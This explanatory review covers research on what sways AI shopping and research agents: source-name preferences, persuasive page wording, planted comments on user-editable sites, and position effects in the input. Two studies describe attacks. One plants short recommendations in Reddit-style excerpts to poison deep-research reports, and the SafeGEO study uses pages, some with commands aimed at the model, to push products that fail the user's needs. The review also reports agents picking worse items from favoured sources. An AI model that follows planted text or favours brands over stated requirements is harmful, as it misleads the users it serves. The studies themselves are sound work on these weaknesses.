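In one test, models chose between three articles about each of 3,855 real news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist label. Telling the models not to be biased towards any source had little effect and sometimes increased the preference. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai et al., 2025) similarly found that, in their citations, models favoured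 outlets they identified as left-leaning, not left-leaning content. The models could recognise an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but struggled to infer them from an article.

### Preferences in live search

In a real search, results from Amazon and Walmart differ in product, description and position on the page, as well as in source. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured source preference under these conditions with 12 agent models and 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for research papers.

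The agent wrote a search query and received up to ten real web results, each with a title, short excerpt and web address. It couldn't open any page. Its instructions were to select every result that met the request.

A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing web addresses or source names. Its judgments matched those of human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other. The researchers then paired results from different sources that met exactly the same requirements. To remove the effect of position, they ran the agent on every rotation of each list, so that each result appeared once in every place. They could then compare, for example, whether the agent selected the Walmart item when it was third with whether it selected the Amazon item in the same place.

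Each comparison ends with the agent selecting only one of the items, or with a tie if it selected both or neither. A plain average would flatter a source that mostly met weak rivals, so Song and colleagues fitted a rating $\beta_s$ for each source $s$, much as chess ratings allow for the strength of opponents. The average source has a rating of 0. Against it, the preference score is:

$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta_s/2}}$$

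The three terms in the denominator are the relative chances that the agent selects only the item from $s$, selects only the other item, or ties. $\nu$ sets how common ties are. In an invented example with $\beta_s$ = 0.4 and $\nu$ = 2, the agent selects only the item from $s$ 30% of the time and only the other item 20% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.10.

Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three areas. Song and colleagues looked at the four most common sources in each area, for a total of 144 combinations of model and source. The preference was statistically significant in 110 of them, with a median score of +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. Amazon's score ranged from −6 in GPT-5.4-nano to +27 in Llama 4 Maverick. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com,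 while half the models avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

The researchers next paired items that differed by one requirement and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. At the median, the agent chose the worse item in 68% of these cases when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from an avoided one. That figure was 19% when both sources were neutral and 2% when the preferred and avoided sources were swapped.

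That contrast probably overstates the effect of the names. The items themselves differed, and a preferred site may write clearer titles or offer products that are better in ways the user didn't list. Song and colleagues also used the same runs to classify the sources and to count these wins, which tends to widen the gap. Two further experiments changed the names.

In the first, the researchers removed web addresses and source names from the same result lists, then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change. The most common sources typically scored +15 or −18, so much of the measured preference seems to come from something other than the explicit name.

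The second experiment swapped the sources of two items that met the same requirements, leaving their titles and text unchanged. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the agent chose an item when it carried the preferred source than when it carried the avoided one. A figure of 27 means that the agent chose the item with the preferred source about 63 times in 100 and the item with the avoided source about 37 times.

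| Model | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

The figure was positive for all 12 models in all three areas, although a few of the hotel results, including Gemini's, could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that the name itself changes what an agent picks, because everything else stayed the same.

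### How training can create the preference

Song and colleagues suspected that models learn to use the source as a shortcut. If the better product in the training examples usually comes from one shop, a model can do well by favouring that shop without comparing the products.

One experiment trained three small models with direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. The products were real but carried the names of invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis. One shop's name was on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of 5,000 training pairs. After training, the models chose between products that met the request equally well.

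With the 50% mix, the models picked that shop about half the time, as they had before training. With the 80% mix, they picked it 70% to 75% of the time, and with the 20% mix, 25% to 29%. The training labels had always rewarded the better product, regardless of the shop.

The same method could undo a preference for a real shop. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time. After training in which Amazon had the better product in half the pairs, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time.

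If a model has seen one shop win 80% of the time, breaking ties in that shop's favour isn't obviously a mistake, and the user loses nothing when the products are equally good. To show harm, the test would also need pairs in which the favoured shop had the worse product. The experiment shows that ordinary, correctly labelled training data can produce a preference nobody intended, but not that the larger commercial models' preferences arose this way.

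### Missing prices and corrected assumptions

When a listing gave no price, the agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying that it usually has low prices. Song and colleagues therefore tested three changes on five models, using pairs of products that met the same requirements. They added the same suitable price to both products, told the model that the web address had no relation to price, or told it that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product with no change and with each one.

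| Model | Before | Price added | "No relation" | "Usually cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price helped the two small Llama-based models most. Qwen3.5 still chose the preferred shop 94% of the time, so a missing price can explain only a little of its preference. It may have been inferring other missing details, such as delivery or returns, or responding to differences in the product descriptions.

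Telling the models to disregard the link between source and price did almost nothing, much like the failed instruction in the news experiment. Telling them that the other shop was cheap worked better, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the operator has to know in advance which shop the model avoids. If one sentence about a shop's prices can move Qwen3.5 by 22 points, an operator could strongly favour a business partner through its instructions to the agent.

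Models follow a clear goal more easily than an order to ignore something. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Nano to put price first when choosing among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%.

### What a trusted name is worth

In the example of the two accounting programs, each seller could praise its own product, but a seller can't write "walmart.com" into the address a search engine returns. This makes the address harder to fake than a claim of verification. However, a seller can often list the same product on a site that agents prefer. Agents then pick it more often, so the site can charge more for the listing. Because most models favour the same sites, switching to another model does little to help a small shop that sells only through its own page.

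Song and colleagues point out that the advantage could grow if agents' choices become training data for later agents. Their training experiment shows how this might happen. The more often a site wins in the data, the more strongly the trained model prefers it, even if some of those wins were due to the site's name.

An impersonator could use a name that resembles a trusted one. Khan and colleagues found that models usually connect an outlet with its web address and social media handles, but mainly when the names look alike. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck. The researchers warn that a deceptive identity might exploit this reliance on appearance. Neither they nor Song and colleagues tested whether a lookalike web address fools an agent. An attacker may find it easier to post on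 a trusted site that accepts outside content, where the address is real.

### When reputation is a fair stand-in

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 conflicts in which two reference tables disagreed about a detail such as an invented person's date of birth, with no other evidence to settle the question. The sources were also invented, so no model could know their track records. The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. The general ranking is sensible, since a civil registry is probably more reliable on birth dates than a stranger online.

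But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference, even though a copied claim has no more support than the original. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

Reputation is a fair substitute for missing information when the user cares about something the text doesn't show, the source's record predicts it, and the name is genuine. A traveller might reasonably prefer a known booking site if two hotels look the same and neither listing mentions refunds. Once the listings state the refund terms, the name should count for less. The price experiment tested this directly, and every model moved in the right direction, though some only barely.

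Choosing a preferred source is harder to defend when its item meets fewer requirements. The judging model in Song and colleagues' study counted a requirement as met only if the title or excerpt gave evidence for it, so some of the "worse" items may have been just as good but poorly described. An agent could guess that a product from a well-known shop has a feature its listing doesn't mention, but that guess is less certain than an explicit statement in the other listing, unless the agent has reason to distrust that listing. The agent could also select as many results as it liked, so it didn't need to leave out the better-documented product.

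## Can persuasive wording on a web page win a model's recommendation?

A small shop controls nearly all the wording on its web page, even though it can't use a famous retailer's address. In experiments, persuasive wording often leads a model to choose one product over another when the two are closely matched. The effect is less predictable when the products differ in ways that matter to the user, and the wording has no effect if the search step doesn't fetch the page.

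Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them. It extends search engine optimization, which tries to move a page up a list of search results. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts GEO edits partly by what they change: the wording, the information, the structure, the sources named, the images, or instructions aimed at the model. Saturation mostly changes the wording.

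### Early results and later tests

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO*. They reported that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%, and that adding citations, quotations and statistics worked well. Their main measure was the number of words in the answer devoted to the page. This count can rise without changing what the model recommends, because a model can write at length about a product it ranks last.

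Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, measured whether a page changed the model's answer. They collected real web passages on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and showed a model two passages at a time, one for each side. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and calculated its win rate as how often the model gave the answer that the passage supported.

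Another model then edited the passages. Compared with a control edit that only thanked the reader at the end, adding scientific references or making the text sound more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Edits that tied the passage to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when the edit was just an opening line saying that the text was about the question, which added no evidence. The five models date from 2023 or earlier, and the prompt limited them to the supplied text, so they couldn't check it against what they had learned in training.

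In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) retested the rewriting styles from the original GEO study, this time measuring how early the model cited the page. In the shopping tasks, the model read about ten products and recommended five. With GPT-4o-mini, an authoritative rewrite moved a retail product up by an average of 0.11 places, while placing an unedited description first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77. None of the original styles gave a statistically significant gain in any of six subject areas. However, with 500 retail queries, 0.11 places is about two standard errors above zero, so a small benefit is possible. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the authoritative rewrite moved retail products down by 0.53 places, but every other style also lowered them, so the authoritative tone probably wasn't the cause.

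Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, found clearer effects from the same styles. Each model ranked every item in a list of seven to ten, in ten shuffled orders, and the researchers compared the target's median rank before and after the edit. With $r_b$ and $r_a$ as those two ranks and $L$ as the length of the list, the gain is:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1}$$

A gain of 1 means the item rose from last place to first. With Llama 3.1 8B, authoritative rewrites gained 0.083, or about three quarters of a place in a list of ten, and the share of target items in first place rose from 9% to 18%. With GPT-4o-mini the gain was 0.048, a little under half a place. Adding citations, quotations and statistics also helped, a result that Nimase and colleagues contrast with those of Wan and colleagues. But these edits can change the content as well as the wording, because a rewriter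 with no other information may have to invent the statistics it adds.

The differences between these studies may come from how much other information the model could use to choose. The passages in Wan and colleagues' study gave opposite answers to the question. Puerto and colleagues used real Amazon searches, and some products matched them better than others. Nimase and colleagues used a short request that named only the type of product, so most items in a list fitted it about equally well, and the wording could have more influence on the choice.

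Their measurements also differ too much to compare effect sizes closely. When Nimase and colleagues used their own procedure to rescore one set of texts that another team had optimized, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05.

### Ratings, prices and endorsements in a simulated shop

Another experiment used an agent that browsed a shop instead of a model that ranked a list. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABxLab, software that intercepts web pages and changes them before an agent reads them. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart.

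In some runs, ABxLab added one of ten lines below one product's title, such as an expert recommendation, a best-seller claim, a warning that the offer would soon end, or a "buy one, get one free" deal. Ten lines, 50 pairs of products and three conditions (no added line, a line on the first product, or a line on the second) made 1,500 runs per model. The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs that had the same rating, and again with pairs that had the same rating and price. In total, they ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models.

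The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that the agent chose a product. In the first four columns, the paired products kept their natural differences, which were at most 10 points out of 100 in rating and 50% in price.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Viewed first | Added line | Added line, same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
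| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | −9.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | −2.0 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | −10.0 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 88.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 9.9 | – |

In most cases, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product it viewed. Of the other order effects in the table, only GPT-5's was statistically significant.

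In the OpenAI reasoning models, the added line mattered mainly when the products were otherwise equal. It shifted GPT-5's choices by 53 points when the products matched in rating and price but by only 13 when they didn't, and the drop was even steeper in o3. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave less priority to real differences, and the line still shifted their choices by more than 30 points when the products differed.

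These averages overstate the power of praise, because some lines described actual terms of sale. An agent that prefers two items for the price of one, or avoids a product that the buyer can't return, is serving its user. Still, the most effective line was an endorsement, a claim that the review site Wirecutter had picked the product as best in its category. The two-for-one offer came second and the best-seller claim third.

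Cherep and colleagues also describe the models' strong response to ratings and prices as bias, though most users who state no preference probably do want the better-rated or cheaper of two similar products. The stronger criticism is that a small difference in rating nearly determines o3's choice, even though, as the researchers note, customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality.

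The comparison with people is also rough. It is based on 30 participants who made 50 choices each, and the added line was the only feature with a statistically significant effect on their choices. They may have chosen partly by taste, which would make every other influence look smaller.

The effect of expert endorsements depended heavily on what the agent knew about its user. In a follow-up with six models, Cherep and colleagues added a sentence saying that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, and the effect nearly vanished. When the sentence said that the user highly valued them, the agents chose the endorsed product almost every time. So agents follow endorsements partly because their instructions leave out the user's preferences.

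### What is a sentence of praise worth?

When two products have the same price, rating and specifications, almost any difference between their pages can decide which one a model chooses. In an October 2026 audit, GPT-4o chose a product with a strong best-seller claim in all 144 equal-price trials, but it also chose a product with one extra neutral sentence nearly every time. A choice rate near 100% is therefore little evidence of how strongly a sentence influences the model.

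Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, got around this by raising the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chose it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model chooses that product at a price premium of $g$, the sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the share is no more than one half:

$$\mathrm{PE} = \inf\{\, g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \,\}$$

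The audit covered 113,472 trials on seven models, with six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The researchers tested eight premiums from 0% to 26% and drew straight lines between them. Suppose the model chooses the praised product in 62% of trials at an 8% premium and in 44% at a 12% premium. The line between these points crosses one half at:

$$8 + (12 - 8) \times \frac{62 - 50}{62 - 44} = 8 + 4 \times \frac{12}{18} \approx 10.7$$

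The sentence is then worth 10.7% of the price, so the seller of a $100 product could charge about $10.70 more before the model chose the rival half the time.

The order of the products could distort this figure, since models often favour the first option. For each pair and premium, Buecheler and colleagues therefore added the sentence to each product equally often, and listed the product with the sentence first in half the trials. For GPT-4o, an expert recommendation was worth 25.7% when the recommended product came first and 13.1% when it came second. With both orders balanced, the figure was 19.8%.

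A simple choice model shows why the price reveals more than the choice rate. Let $u$ be the pull of the sentence and $s$ the model's sensitivity to each percentage point of extra price:

$$S(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u - s g)}}$$

The share reaches one half when $u = sg$, so the price-equivalent is $u/s$. With $s$ = 0.5, a sentence with a pull of 5 wins 99.3% of equal-price choices and is worth 10% of the price, while one with a pull of 10 wins 99.995% and is worth 20%. In 144 trials, the first would lose about once and the second almost certainly never, so their choice rates would look the same even though the second is worth twice as much.

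This is roughly what happened with GPT-4o. When prices were equal, it chose the headphones with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of sentence, but the sentences' price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The table gives results for several sentences, as percentages of the price. Jev is the decision model that returns a probability for each option.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o, headphones | GPT-4o, coffee machines | Claude Sonnet, headphones | Jev, headphones |
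|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 or less | 0.2 |
| Few left in stock | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0 or less | 0.3 |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 15.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Top seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.4 |
| Relevant experts recommend it | 19.8 | 21.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Most buyers keep it | 22.3 | over 26 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

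In GPT-4o's choices between headphones, the best-seller claim was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. It was still worth 10.6% when compared with a neutral sentence of the same length, so most of the effect came from what the sentence claimed. A coffee machine endorsement from audio experts was worth only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for one from experts in the right field. A page that repeats general praise may therefore gain less than one with a single claim that fits the product.

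The claims about experts and customers are informative if true, so a model could reasonably accept a slightly higher price because of them. The result in the last row of the table is harder to defend, because the two descriptions gave the same fact in different words. One said that nine in ten buyers keep the product, and the other said that one in ten returns it. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% premium for the favourable wording. It chose that product in only 72% of trials at equal prices, but the preference faded slowly as the price rose. This could happen if the wording decided the choice for some pairs or positions and hardly mattered for others.

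Price-equivalents don't rank models by gullibility, because they also depend on $s$. Claude Sonnet often chose the expert-endorsed headphones at equal prices but stopped choosing them when they cost slightly more. Amazon's Nova Micro hardly responded to price at all. When two identical products differed in price by 10%, it bought the more expensive one almost half the time, and it still chose a product with a strong best-seller claim at more than double the price. A high price-equivalent for Nova Micro would mostly reflect its weak response to price.

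The exact percentages are also uncertain. GPT-4o's figure for the best-seller claim ranged from 10% to over 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and rephrasing the task moved the figures for strong claims by up to about 8 points. In a smaller test on one pair of products, Buecheler and colleagues had a model rewrite the full description in twelve ways while keeping every fact and claim. GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%, so ordinary differences in wording can be worth several per cent of the price.

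GPT-4o, the only text-writing model given the full set of tests, dates from 2024. The design also favours praise, because the two products otherwise differ only in price.

### Can praise sell a product that doesn't meet the user's needs?

In the price audit, a user who got the praised product at the same price lost nothing. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seller's pages for products that were worse choices, often because they failed a stated requirement. The researchers wrote 600 requests for products such as baby monitors, office chairs and meeting-transcription software, and used ChatGPT's shopping research to collect candidates and web sources. For each request, they picked three products other than the best one and had GPT-5.5 write a short seller's page for each. The model under test read one of these pages at a time, along with the other sources, and ranked the products.

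The researchers tested 22 kinds of page. Many made false claims, left out a product's drawbacks or gave the model commands, so the study's largest effect, an increase of 83.2 percentage points in how often the product reached the top three, does not measure framing. The closest match to saturation is a page that emphasized the product's popularity and other weakly relevant strengths. It was designed to add no false claim that the product met the user's needs. The table compares it with a truthful page in the same ten-line format, which stated the product's important drawback.

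| Model | In top three, truthful page | In top three, popularity page | Top pick fails a requirement, truthful page | Top pick fails a requirement, popularity page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.3% | 16.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 73.4% | 24.2% | 78.2% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 89.0% | 41.1% | 88.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger and newer model, was the most resistant. Even so, the share of worse products in its top three rose from 4.6% to 72.6%, averaged over the eight most realistic kinds of page, including some with false claims.

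These effects are much larger than those in the ranking studies, where an authoritative rewrite gained only a fraction of a place. One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues built their pages around the needs in each request, while the rewriters in the earlier benchmarks didn't know what the user would ask. A real seller doesn't see the request either, but can guess that people buying a baby monitor care about safety. The fixed length may also have contributed. In a ten-line page, lines about popularity replace other content from the truthful page, so adding praise may also have removed useful facts.

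The worse product mostly displaced other mediocre options from the top three. With Gemma, a best choice still appeared there 67.5% of the time, down from 71.2%. But the product in first place usually failed a requirement, as the table shows, so an agent that buys its top choice would usually buy the wrong product.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether Gemma's answers still identified the product's shortcoming. Even when they did, the product reached the top three 58.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% when they didn't.

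### The page has to reach the model first

In all these experiments the model was certain to receive the page or could open it directly. As Kong, Wang and Jin (2026) point out in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, most GEO tests supply the text directly or use a controlled search system. On the open web, a search system first retrieves candidate pages, often reorders them, and passes only a few to the model. The chance that an answer cites a page is therefore a product:

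$$\Pr(\text{cited}) = \Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Suppose a search system retrieves a page 50% of the time, and the model cites it in 40% of those cases, so the page is cited 20% of the time overall. If a more persuasive rewrite raises the citation rate to 44% but lowers the retrieval rate to 42%, the overall rate falls to about 18.5%.

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a search system with 171,003 web pages. They rewrote a page, put it back in the collection and ran the same search again. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), rewriting only the main text cut the page's presence in the top 20 search results by about 9%, its presence in the top 10 after reordering by 16%, and its final citations by 6%. The system's first search step matched words in the query with words on the page, so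 a rewrite that replaced plain terms with grander ones could easily lose matches. Improving titles, headings and page descriptions helped limit these losses.

However, the method probably makes rewriting look worse than it is. Kim and colleagues chose each page from those that had already reached the model, so a rewrite could lower the page's presence much more than raise it. The experiment is weaker evidence about an obscure page that a better title or clearer text might bring into the results for the first time.

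Rivals can also rewrite their pages. When Puerto and colleagues applied the same method to more of the products in a list, the average benefit shrank, approaching zero when every product was included, because one product can move up a ranking only if another moves down. A seller may still feel compelled to rewrite a page, since rivals' rewrites can push an unedited one down.

### Pages that anyone can edit

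A seller whose own page never reaches the model can try to add text to a page that does. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a long report with sources. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit and YouTube. The same few pages often came up for differently worded questions, so an attacker wouldn't need to predict the exact question.

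The researchers intercepted the agent's search results and, for each topic, added about 13 words recommending an invented business or product to the excerpt from one frequently retrieved page. They didn't post anything online. The table shows how often the agent received the altered excerpt and how often its report named the invented business or product.

| Agent | Received the excerpt | Named the invention | Named it, if received |
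|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The recommendation in this experiment was false, so the figures show how often a planted comment can reach a report, not how much its wording matters. A truthful but one-sided comment would pass through the same steps. Longer pages gave only limited protection. When the agents received full Reddit threads with a longer recommendation at the end, they still named the invention in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had retrieved an altered thread, even though the added text made up no more than 4% of the material.

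Results varied by topic. Agents that received the altered excerpt named an invented alternative to a roadside-assistance club in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in at most 30%. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the agents never received an altered excerpt, because few user-written pages came up repeatedly.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini to write their reports. Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without publishing false content, so they counted those agents' citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three of 748) in OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages than it cited, but the gap suggests that exposure depends heavily on the product.

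Zhang and colleagues report that, after an early draft of their paper drew publicity, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements changed their practices and said that bad actors were already attempting such attacks. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 supplement questions adapted from such communities. Co-STORM received the altered excerpt for 99 of the questions and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. Neither the moderators' account nor the simulation shows how often a real attack has changed what someone bought or took.

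Google's AI Overviews, which places generated summaries above search results, once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Nobody had planted the joke to fool a model, and the advice was absurd enough for readers to notice. Ordinary product praise would be much harder to spot. Marketers say that optimizing pages for AI systems has increased their customers' profits, but the evidence Zhang and colleagues cite consists of anecdotal reports and case studies, which can't separate the effect of persuasive wording from that of better search placement or a better product.

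## Does it matter where in the input the information stands?

A page's position in the context window can affect how well a model uses it. In 2023, this effect was large in some models. As of 2026, it is small when a large model looks up a fact, but it can still be severe when the model has to notice which task it should do.

### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, placing each question after 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search program could find that lacked it. The researchers varied the answer passage's position among the others.

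The table shows accuracy in per cent with 20 passages, with the answer passage alone, and with no passages, when the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

| Model | No passages | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
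| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22 points lower when the answer passage was tenth instead of first, which was slightly worse than its score with no passages. This comparison is a little unfair because the prompt told the model to use only the search results, which may have kept it from giving answers it could produce without them. The other three models did better with the passages than without them, wherever the answer appeared.

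Even in 2023, the effect was small in some models, with accuracy varying by less than 5 points in Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B. The 19 distracting passages lowered Claude 1.3's accuracy by at least 16 points even with the answer in the best place, nearly four times as much as moving the answer from the best place to the worst.

Search results usually list the best match first, so a model might have learned to favor the first passage. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distracting passages and told the models that the order was random. The curve became slightly flatter but kept its shape. It also kept its shape when they replaced the distracting passages with random ones, although accuracy rose.

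Their second task needed no understanding of language. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random strings and had to return the string paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, but the accuracy of the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with a longer context window fell to 45.6% when the pair was at the worst position in the longest list. That model scored 100% when the prompt included the given string both before and after the list. Putting the question before and after the Wikipedia passages made little difference, so knowing in advance what to look for helped with exact matching much more than with choosing among similar passages.

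### The same test on newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage test on eight models in four languages, with 500 questions per language and the answer passage in the same five places. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst places for models answering without a thinking step.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
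|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Average of all eight | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English is about ten questions out of 500. Some of that may be noise, because the gap is the difference between the best and worst of five scores, and any random variation in the answers pushes it above zero. Most models still did somewhat better when the answer was near the start or end of the input. When Li and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, accuracy became nearly the same at every position.

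The fall from 22 points to about 3 overstates the progress. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the worst case in 2023, when Claude 1.3 already had a gap of 4 points. The new test is also easier, because its distracting passages are picked at random from the same dataset rather than being close matches from a search.

Training on longer texts probably explains part of the improvement. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one large model, Hunyuan-A13B, through such training. At first, the model gave the right answer a particularly low probability when the relevant text was between 30% and 80% of the way through the input. The dip shrank as training went on.

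Position still affects some models. *BERAG* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images with the help of 20 documents. The older Qwen2-VL did badly when the right document was in places 5 to 12. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, was better overall but still strongly favoured the first four places.

### The order of multiple-choice options

Li and colleagues also used about 14,000 four-option exam questions. In one run the correct answer was always A, in the next always B, and so on. A model unaffected by the order would score the same in every run. The table shows the gap in points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring letters for four kinds of prompt.

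| Model | Direct answer | Direct, after five examples | Step by step | Step by step, after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in most cases. GPT-5.2 was an exception, and its gap was largest when it reasoned after seeing five worked examples. Examples can add their own bias, perhaps because their correct answers fall on some letters more often than others. This may explain why Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy fell by 57 points when the correct answer moved from A to B.

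The gaps were often larger in languages other than English, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B's was 29.5 in Arabic. But DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed within 3.4 points in all five languages.

These gaps could come from a preference for a letter or for a position, since A normally comes first. *GYROval* (2026) describes this as a continuing dispute and cites early work in which reordering the options lowered performance by 13% to 75%. The distinction matters for an attacker because search results usually have no letters, so a seller might be able to exploit a preference for the first position there but not a preference for the letter A.

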